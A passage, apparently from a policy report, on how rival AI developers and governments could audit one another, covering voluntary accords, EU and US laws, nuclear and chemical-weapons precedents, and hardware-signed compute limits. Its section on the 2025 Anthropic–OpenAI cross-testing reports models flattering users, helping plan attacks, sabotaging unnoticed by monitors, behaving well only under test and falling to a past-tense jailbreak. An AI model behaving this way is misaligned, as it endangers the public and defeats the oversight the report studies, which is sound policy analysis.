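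These exercises help with competence and common standards, but they provide little evidence about whether auditors can keep secrets. Anyone can download the models tested in the first two, so their developers revealed nothing by taking part. The members are also mostly American allies. A Chinese institute could join a similar exercise at little risk to either side. Its staff and an American team could work side by side to run one set of tests on an American and a Chinese open-weight model, much as ABACC pairs its inspectors. If they disagreed about a result, both would have seen the same evidence.

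### An international AI agency

Some researchers want the network to grow into something like the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the national institutes would first test models themselves, then share data and methods. Governments would turn the best methods into common standards at the regular AI summits. An International AI Agency would later check compliance, at first through published documents and remote monitoring, and eventually by inspecting data centres. Countries without agency-certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

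Critics object that governments disagree about the risks of AI, that nobody can inspect software the way they inspect uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the risks, that training needs enormous and visible data centres, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The agency's record in Iran is more mixed. Its inspectors found unexplained uranium at undeclared sites there, so they could clearly embarrass their host, but the agency could not make Iran accept the inspectors it wanted to send.

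Belfield expects the institutes to share information with one another, such as when a company plans to begin training. A developer that confided in one government would then be confiding in several. The developer would see this as a leak, but a competitor deciding whether to pause needs this kind of information, and an agency that included both rivals could give it to them on equal terms.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the existing institutes more power. A network of institutes would oversee audits of models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposals the paper reviews set different thresholds for which models to cover, from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations in training. This is a 10,000-fold range, so the number of inspectors would also vary widely.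 The paper also cites UK AISI's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A decision to pause would therefore rest partly on judgement, and a Chinese company would care a great deal about who exercised it.

Governments have disagreed from the start about whether to admit China. Britain invited it to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, over objections from politicians including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Chinese officials signed the summit's declaration but did not join the smaller meeting on the second day, which dealt with government testing of models. Belfield describes a similar split at the later summits, with a large track that included China and a smaller one for American allies. In 2025 China proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai.

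The case for starting without China is that allies can share dangerous test questions and agree on details quickly, while a Chinese official on the staff might report home, as the American technicians in Iraq did. The case for admitting China early is that states rarely trust rules they had no part in writing, and Belfield's link to chip imports would confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety is a pretext for holding China back. The IAEA's history gives some support to both positions, since the United States and the Soviet Union belonged from the beginning, in 1957, while China joined only in 1984.

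The agency's staffing should probably depend on its purpose. An agency of allies can develop good tests and hold American and European companies to one standard, but it cannot verify a pause between American and Chinese developers, because the Chinese would not admit its inspectors or believe its reports. Some treaty drafters would avoid the choice by having states verify compliance in parallel.

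### The shortage of unattached experts

All four designs need people who understand frontier AI and are acceptable to both sides. Most people with the right experience gained it at a leading developer, because hardly anyone else can afford to train a frontier model. Belfield sees an advantage in this concentration, since governments would have to regulate only five to ten of the largest companies. But it also means an agency would have to recruit most of its inspectors from the companies they would inspect.

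Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the world could lead an examination of a frontier training run. If 800 of them work for a leading developer, recently did so or own its shares, excluding them leaves 200. If three-quarters of those are American or Chinese citizens, excluding them too leaves 50. If each side then rejects 20 of the 50, between 10 and 30 remain, depending on how many people both sides reject. Even in nuclear inspection, which has trained specialists for decades, Iran could remove a third of the most experienced group by objecting to a few of them.

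An agency could train newcomers, as UNMOVIC did when it set out to build a pool of 350 experts. This would take years, and the recruits' knowledge would quickly go out of date unless they kept working with new models. The agency could also require recruits to sell their shares in developers and not to work for developers for some time after they leave, but it would have to pay them enough to accept those terms.

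Hiring some people with known ties and balancing them may be more practical. A team might include a former OpenAI engineer and a former Anthropic engineer, both on long contracts with the agency. They would examine the same raw data and either sign one report or publish their disagreement. Each company would then have some reason to trust at least one of the signatures. For American and Chinese developers, the agency would also need to protect both engineers from pressure by their own governments, which could still target their families at home.

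## Powers to compel and punish

Suppose a former OpenAI engineer and a former Anthropic engineer both sign a report that finds a serious fault at OpenAI. Whether OpenAI has to act on the report depends on the powers that the rivals or their governments have given the auditor.

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and nobody knew who was running it, an auditor with a power of access could make every developer hand over its logs. With a power to publish, the auditor could tell the public what was in the logs, even if the developers objected. With a power to attribute blame, it could name the company responsible. Powers to block deployment and to impose fines would let it order that company to withdraw the model and pay a fine.

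In the game from the earlier sections, access and publication change what company A believes about company B, while blocking and fines change what B gains by cheating. Attribution, or identifying who cheated, affects both. Suppose electricity records show that somebody trained a huge model in a shared data centre during a pause. Until an investigator establishes which tenant did it, nobody can penalise the cheat, and each tenant has reason to suspect the others.

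### Too weak to help, too strong to accept

An auditor with none of these powers depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation, and a developer that is cheating will stop cooperating when the auditor most needs it to. But if an auditor has all of them, it can ruin a company by mistake or to benefit a rival.

The version of the game in which going ahead alone is worth 4 shows both problems. There, both companies get 3 if they hold back and 1 if they go ahead, and no amount of trust is enough to make holding back worthwhile. Let the auditor impose a penalty worth X on any company it flags. It flags a share d of cheaters and wrongly flags a share f of companies that comply. A company that is sure its rival will hold back gets 3 − fX by complying and 4 − dX by cheating, so the penalty deters cheating only when:

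X > 1 / (d − f)

The company must also be willing to accept the auditor. If refusing means that both companies go ahead, refusal is worth 1, and the company accepts only when 3 − fX is greater than 1, which means:

X < 2 / f

If the auditor catches 80% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of compliant companies, any penalty between about 1.3 and 40 is large enough to deter cheating and small enough for companies to accept. But a company that suspects the auditor of favouring its rival might estimate its own chance of being falsely accused at 50%, and the penalty would then have to be between about 3.3 and 4. If that estimate rises above about 53%, no penalty meets both conditions.

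Larger penalties also give a company more reason to control the auditor. If a cheating company can cut its chance of being caught from 80% to 40% by getting friends appointed, its expected penalty falls by 0.8 points when the penalty is 2 and by 8 points when it is 20. Larger fines also don't help a reader who suspects that this has already happened, because B probably knows whether the auditor is protecting it, and if it is protected, B can ignore a fine of any size.

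Errors matter most when the auditor can block a model. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti points out that although a model without a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, a model that does well on a test of the capability is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence of safety instead. Their rule would let an auditor block a model after an inconclusive test, which would protect the public better but give companies that distrust the auditor more to fear.

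### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 gives an auditor none of the five powers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it alongside President Trump.

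Each company promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This question is narrow because a weak control can still operate as intended. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor.

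A bad finding goes to a committee of the company's independent directors, which is supposed to make sure managers fix the problem. This oversight has some force because directors can dismiss a chief executive. But none of the Accord's four layers of controls requires a company to show the report to the other signatories, who would need it to decide whether to hold back.

### European powers over foreign companies

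The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. They can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

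These rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. An American and a Chinese developer could therefore face the same auditor without either having chosen it. But the Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so each developer might learn little about the other. The Act is also a poor tool for policing a pause, because a company could train a model secretly and keep it out of Europe.

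Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. The developer picks the evaluators and includes their reports in its submission to the AI Office. It can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are so scarce that developers may need this exception fairly often.

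OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that did not sign the Code must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance another way.

Fining a foreign company can bring its government into the dispute. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, Trump threatened to respond with trade measures. A large fine against an American AI developer could easily provoke the same reaction, and the Commission would then have to consider the cost to European exporters as well as the evidence about the model.

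### American states

The American states with frontier safety laws have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The developer hires the auditor, and the state can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks the law. The law makes no exception for foreign developers, but Illinois could do little to one that does no business there.

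Two other California bills deal with auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. A developer that failed a review would lose both the certificate and the defence. Foreign developers could also apply, but the defence would be of little use to a company that can't be sued in California. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require auditors who carry out state-mandated AI audits to register with a state agency, and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. It would not force any developer to accept an auditor.

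A rival could not learn from the Illinois audits or a California certificate whether a company had paused. But an annual audit would at least give outsiders a regular date to expect news, and a company that missed that date would have to explain why.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. The first would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The company could pay the auditor but could not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor would have access to the staff, records and systems it reasonably needed, though the company could forbid it to take notes or require it to read documents on site. The company would have 30 days to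 publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months to the company and a new Commerce Department official at the same time, so the company could not soften the report before the government saw it.

The verifier could not itself block a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

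Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over 90 days. A company that expected to earn an extra $2 billion by launching three months early might still prefer to pay, so the bill also makes wilful violations a crime. Other breaches of the audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

If the verifier can only refer cases and the Secretary decides whether to block, companies have less reason to capture the verifier, and a court can more easily review the decision. But companies can also lobby the Secretary, whose department promotes American industry. Fathom (2026) recommends that the government be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

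Rivals would also have trouble comparing audit results. The annual audit checks each developer against its own framework, so a company with modest promises can pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. Federal minimum requirements would limit this difference but not remove it. The six-monthly assessments share the goal that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, but each verifier would propose its own methods for judging this. Fathom welcomes competition between methods, but two companies that wanted to compare their results would probably have to hire the same verifier.

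The bill covers any frontier developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. The revenue threshold counts affiliates, so the bill might require a licensed verifier for a large group such as Alibaba but not for a smaller Chinese developer with an equally capable model. To comply, Alibaba would have to give an American-licensed verifier unredacted records and let it report to the Commerce Department. The Chinese government would probably forbid that, and the US government could then penalize Alibaba's American business but could not get the records.

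| Arrangement | Who must accept an auditor | Who picks it | After a bad finding | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Each company | The company's board committee oversees the repair | None signed |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The AI Office or the Commission | Restriction or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover | Covered if they sell in the EU |
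| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | The developer | The developer reassesses the risk; the AI Office sees the report | Covered if they sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | The developer | Civil penalties if the developer broke the law | Covered in principle |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Nobody | The developer, from designated bodies | No certificate and no legal defence | May apply |
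| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers | The developer; the largest choose from a licensed list | Penalties for breaches; emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce | Covered if in US commerce |

### Events since October

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

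The November elections improved the prospects for compulsory audits. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, was reworking it and might go ahead without the other, Republican Jay Obernolte. Her version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for compulsory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

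The original bill could also weaken existing rules, because it would prevent states from imposing their own audit duties. Trahan's office names the Illinois law among the bill's targets. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that her revision of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. In a panel covered by *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), an industry representative argued for one national standard, while a privacy advocate wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A single standard would make reports easier for rivals to compare, provided it was at least as demanding as the Illinois law.

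Nobody yet knows how much compulsion the developers would accept. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that many AI leaders have said governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, but have not made clear how much oversight they would tolerate. How much they accept may depend on whether the rules also bind their competitors.

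### Who audits the auditors

An auditor whose report can lead to a fine or a ban needs supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could punish auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors at several tiers and endorse their specialities, so a group might qualify to judge biological risks but not a company's information security.

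They also propose rules to address the conflicts of interest discussed earlier. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job.

Their four assurance levels would show readers how much to rely on a report. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the first level, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, it sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. These levels depend partly on the power of access, because an auditor must rely on a company's word if the company can refuse to show it the records.

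Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, for instance when the company changes its model. This would be especially useful during a pause. A report that B had stopped training in March should not reassure A in June if B has since rented another data centre.

The PCAOB's record suggests that such supervision finds many problems. Its staff found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The PCAOB can also penalize a firm by publishing its criticisms of the firm's quality controls, which stay confidential unless the firm fails to address them within a year. An AI oversight board could do the same, which would give auditors time to improve without letting them keep unresolved criticisms secret.

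Even so, an overseer needs political support to survive. In 2025 House Republicans voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board survived because Senate rules kept the measure out of a budget bill. A board that depends on the US government's approval would also do little to persuade a Chinese developer that an American auditor was fair.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule resembles the clawback in the model by Bova and colleagues. But the exception might encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and a rival developer reading a long list would struggle to tell which warnings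 mattered.

The threat to close an auditor is also less convincing when there are few of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large international accounting firms remained. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, American prosecutors made it pay $456 million but did not put it on trial, partly because a conviction might have left only three. If a government had only two or three competent AI safety auditors, they would know that it was similarly reluctant to close one.

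### Confidential reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear operators accept thorough reviews from bodies that cannot fine them or close their plants. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch people work, then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings or the reports.

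However, INPO gathers the chief executives in private once a year, and its head has traditionally shown them how each plant was rated. An executive whose plant came last has to sit among colleagues who know that an accident there could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the operators hostages of each other.

Insurance also gives the operators a financial reason to care about their ratings and one another's safety. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, they share the cost of one another's accidents. A federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage to the public than that plant's own insurance covers.

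INPO could be candid in private because a regulator with stronger powers backed it up. For years, its criticism alone had little effect on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its top management was to blame, which helped to push out its two most senior executives soon afterwards.

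The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review to other countries. Its members include operators in the United States, Russia and China, and it keeps their reviews confidential too. But no worldwide regulator backs it, and no single insurer can make all its members pay for poor results. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it reviewed plants more often and began to look more closely at emergency planning and plant design, which suggests that earlier reviews had left out important risks.

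INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shows them to the other operators, which is roughly the opposite of what METR did in its assessment of four AI developers in early 2026. INPO's arrangement would better suit companies considering a pause. The heads of the leading developers could hear one another's results in a private meeting, with a competition lawyer present, and nobody would have to publish anything that could help an outsider build a better model.

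A mutual insurer might make developers take auditors' findings more seriously. Suppose five developers agreed to split the cost of any AI accident equally, up to a total of $10 billion. If carelessness by developer B added one percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion accident, developer A's expected cost would rise by $20 million. That is small compared with the value of a lead in AI, but it would give A a good reason to demand B's audit rating.

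The comparison with INPO has limits. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an operator could not use a neighbour's bad rating to take the neighbour's customers, but an AI developer could use a rival's leaked rating in its next sales pitch. INPO was also meant to help every plant improve, and did not have to catch members that would profit from breaking an agreement. A member with that motive would be less open with visiting engineers.

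### Naming those who used chemical weapons

A new power that some members strongly oppose may not last, as happened at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For years its investigators in Syria could say whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A joint mission with the United Nations, set up in 2015 to identify those responsible, blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the mission's mandate, and it ended in November 2017.

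Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018 and called a special conference of OPCW members for that June. On 27 June the members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among those who voted against. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 77%, but the 82 supporters were fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members.

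Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention had created the OPCW as a technical body with no mandate to assign blame, and that members would have to amend the treaty to give it one. It also argued that only the UN Security Council could hold states responsible, and that Western governments were turning the OPCW into a political weapon.

Supporters replied that the Convention lets the conference of members oversee compliance and act to promote the Convention's purpose. They argued that because the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons, finding out who used them is part of checking compliance. They added that the Security Council would keep its power to punish, and that Russia had used its veto there to end the previous investigation. The point about the veto was strong, since Russia was insisting on going through the Security Council just after blocking an investigation there.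 But Russia also had a reasonable legal point, because the Convention does not expressly give the staff the task of identifying who used chemical weapons.

The dispute continued after the vote. That October, the Dutch government revealed that in April it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Russia denied trying to hack the organisation. In November, Russia and China asked for a group of experts to examine the decision, and members rejected the request by 82 votes to 30. Members also approved the budget that paid for the new investigators, by 99 votes to 27.

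Syria refused to let the new investigators in, so they worked from samples, interviews and images obtained elsewhere. In 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. The OPCW could not fine Syria, but in April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Neither Syria nor Russia left the organisation. The power to name culprits therefore led to a penalty without destroying the OPCW, but because of it the investigators lost the cooperation of the state they most needed to examine.

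Rival AI powers would probably do better to decide whether an auditor can assign blame before anyone has been accused. In 2018 Russia and Syria opposed letting the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons assign blame for chemical attacks, a power they could see was likely to hurt them. The United States and China do not yet know whose developers will cause the next serious accident or break the first agreement, so each still has some reason to want an auditor that can name the other's developers when they are at fault.

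## Replacing one trusted auditor with several checks

An auditor that can assign blame is a bigger threat to a company that distrusts it. Rivals can reduce this threat by combining several checks, so that their decision to hold back doesn't depend on one auditor's honesty. They can test each other's models, let each government collect its own evidence, or build hardware that confirms how much computing a training run used, though all of these still require some trust.

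### Testing each other's models

The main example is still the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms. Both companies used the ordinary developer API, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters would not interrupt the tests. The companies exchanged results before publishing them in August, to catch misunderstandings.

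Anthropic had one version of Claude play the users in long simulated conversations and another score the answers. When their instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped users who wanted to plan terrorist attacks or buy nuclear material, usually after a simple request. Every model from either company except o3 tended to flatter users. Anthropic also published a result that looked bad for its own models, which were better than OpenAI's at carrying out sabotage without a monitor noticing. It attributed most of that gap to a test set-up that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

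OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming. The Claude models were most vulnerable to a simple jailbreak that rephrases a harmful request as a question about the past.

Each company's methods accidentally put the other at a disadvantage. Anthropic's main tests had models operate software tools through a text format it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked a tactful refusal as a failure, and made this kind of mistake more often with Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude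 and OpenAI's reasoning models on one jailbreak test. Both companies disclosed these problems, but a less scrupulous tester could have published the raw scores alone.

A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults, so its praise is persuasive, like the clean report from the auditor eager to catch B in the earlier example. But readers have to trust that the two companies have not agreed to go easy on each other. A company considering a pause would also learn very little from these tests, because testing a model already on sale cannot show whether its developer is training another.

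### Why they have not done it again

AiNews' *openai and anthropic share models for joint ai safety testing* reports that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped to continue the joint testing and extend it to more subjects and future models. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had nearly agreed to a second round. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the agreement would have been legally binding, covered only commercially available models, and barred each company from keeping the other's data.

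Rai described the talks as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. His account relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, but no signed deal has become public.

Ehsan suggests two explanations. The first is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Developers do worry about this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. But the proposed tests covered only models that anyone can already pay to use, so they would have added little to the risk.

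His other explanation is legal liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about a fault and OpenAI released the model anyway, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. A company's lawyers could plausibly worry about this, but a warning from METR would create much the same evidence, and both companies have since given METR access.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave a more ordinary reason in 2025. They expected such exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety testing because the exercises take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers with less effort. Published tests are easier to repeat, but a developer can also train its model to pass them.

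The effort of mutual testing grows quickly with the number of companies. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies test one another's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He said his competitors had not agreed. With nine companies, each would have to test eight others, for a total of 72 examinations per round of releases, compared with nine for one shared auditor.

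### Two auditors with opposite biases

Rivals could keep most of the benefit of a suspicious examiner if each named an auditor and both auditors examined both companies. Suppose company A thinks there is a 50% chance that B's auditor would hide B's violations, but is sure that its own auditor would not. B has the same fears in reverse. The other numbers are the same as in the earlier example. A starts with a belief of 0.6 and needs 0.8 to hold back, and an honest auditor catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant companies.

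A clean report from B's auditor alone would raise A's belief to only 0.71, while one from A's own auditor would raise it to 0.88. If both reports are clean and the auditors make their mistakes independently, the calculation is:

- Chance of two clean reports if B complies: 0.95 × 0.975 ≈ 0.93
- Chance of two clean reports if B is cheating: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12
- A's new belief that B complies: (0.6 × 0.93) / (0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.12) ≈ 0.92

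Clean reports on A also raise B's belief to 0.92, so both companies hold back. With either auditor alone, one company's belief would have stayed at 0.71 and it would have gone ahead. The other would have realized this and done the same.

Now suppose that both auditors run the same tests on the same records, so B's auditor misses every violation that A's auditor misses. If B is cheating, the chance of two clean reports is then 0.20 instead of 0.12. If the auditors also share their false alarms, the chance of two clean reports when B complies is 0.95, and A's belief after seeing them is 0.88, the same as after a clean report from its own auditor alone. A company with a threshold of 0.9 would hold back after two independent reports but not after these two.

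Auditors with opposite loyalties are unlikely to both cover up for the same company, but they can still make the same honest mistake. Both might rely on a list of data centres that B wrote, or test a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. They might have learned their methods at the same developer. In the 2025 exercise, both companies used AI models to grade answers, so a weakness common to AI graders could have affected both sets of results. Rivals should therefore ask their auditors to use different methods and choose their own samples.

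Having several auditors does not guarantee a second opinion. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said it wanted evaluators with "diverse expertise and approaches", but its four evaluators mostly examine different subjects. If Apollo misses a sign of scheming, Goodfire's study of another training run may well not reveal it.

Adding independent auditors also increases the chance of a false alarm. If one auditor examines two compliant companies every three months, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 34%. With two independent auditors, it rises to 56%. The companies would need to agree in advance on what happens when the auditors disagree. For instance, a third evaluator could repeat the disputed test before anyone resumes training.

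### Two governments that check for themselves

The United States and China could go further and each judge compliance for itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement along these lines. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The two countries would lead an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. The agreement would also support each government's own compliance checks.

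The draft's rules are mostly numerical limits. It prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The higher limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by following supply chains, monitoring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers.

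This arrangement would reduce the need for trust only if the technical body gave both governments its measurements as well as its conclusions. Suppose it recorded the power use of a Chinese data centre and concluded that the chips were only answering users' questions. American analysts could compare the record with their own intelligence and might reach a different conclusion. Washington would not need to trust the body's judgement, but it would need to trust that nobody had altered the record. American and Chinese inspectors could collect the data together, each watching for tampering.

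A government that checks for itself can still be wrong. In 2003 the American government trusted its own judgement about Iraq over UNMOVIC's findings, and was wrong about the weapons stockpiles. If Washington accused Beijing on the basis of secret intelligence, neither Beijing nor the other countries in the agreement could examine the evidence. Most of those other countries have no comparable intelligence services, so they would still depend on the technical body.

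Companies would depend on their governments too. OpenAI cannot send a satellite over a Chinese data centre, so if American officials told it that a Chinese rival had stopped training, it would have to trust them. Passing more data to both governments also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

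### How sealed hardware could confirm a claim

Technical checks might avoid some of this leakage by letting outsiders confirm one fact without seeing the secrets behind it. Dong Ting's proposal to cooperate before trust is restored relies partly on such methods. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) contains the most ambitious version. It argues that rival powers would struggle to find a third party they all trusted to inspect them, and proposes using hardware instead.

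Suppose company B promises not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations. The hardware could confirm this as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case, together with a small "guarantee processor".
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore keep a record of the chip's work.
3. The guarantee processor signs its record with a secret digital key. Others can check the signature, but they can't forge it without the key.
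4. The processors send one another encrypted records and add up the work that thousands of chips did on one model.
5. B gives its rival a signed statement that the total was below 10^25. The statement doesn't reveal the exact total, the model or the training data.

If someone tries to open a case, the case erases the key of the chip inside, which can then no longer sign anything. The designers could also make the case destroy the chip.

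For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would complete about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in ten days. B could still get its signed statement at that point, but not after twelve days, when the total would be just over the limit. The rival would learn only whether B had exceeded the limit.

The statement covers only chips that have these cases. If B also owned a warehouse of older chips, it could train a forbidden model there and still produce a true statement about the chips with cases. Someone would have to establish that B had no other large supply of chips, and the hardware can't do that by itself.

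The guarantee processors could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a run that passed the limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors might require a software update every three months and block the chip if the update did not arrive. A group of states could control the updates, so that no single country could change the rules. But if those states disagreed and stopped approving updates, every data centre that used the system might have to shut down.

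### Six layers and their weak points

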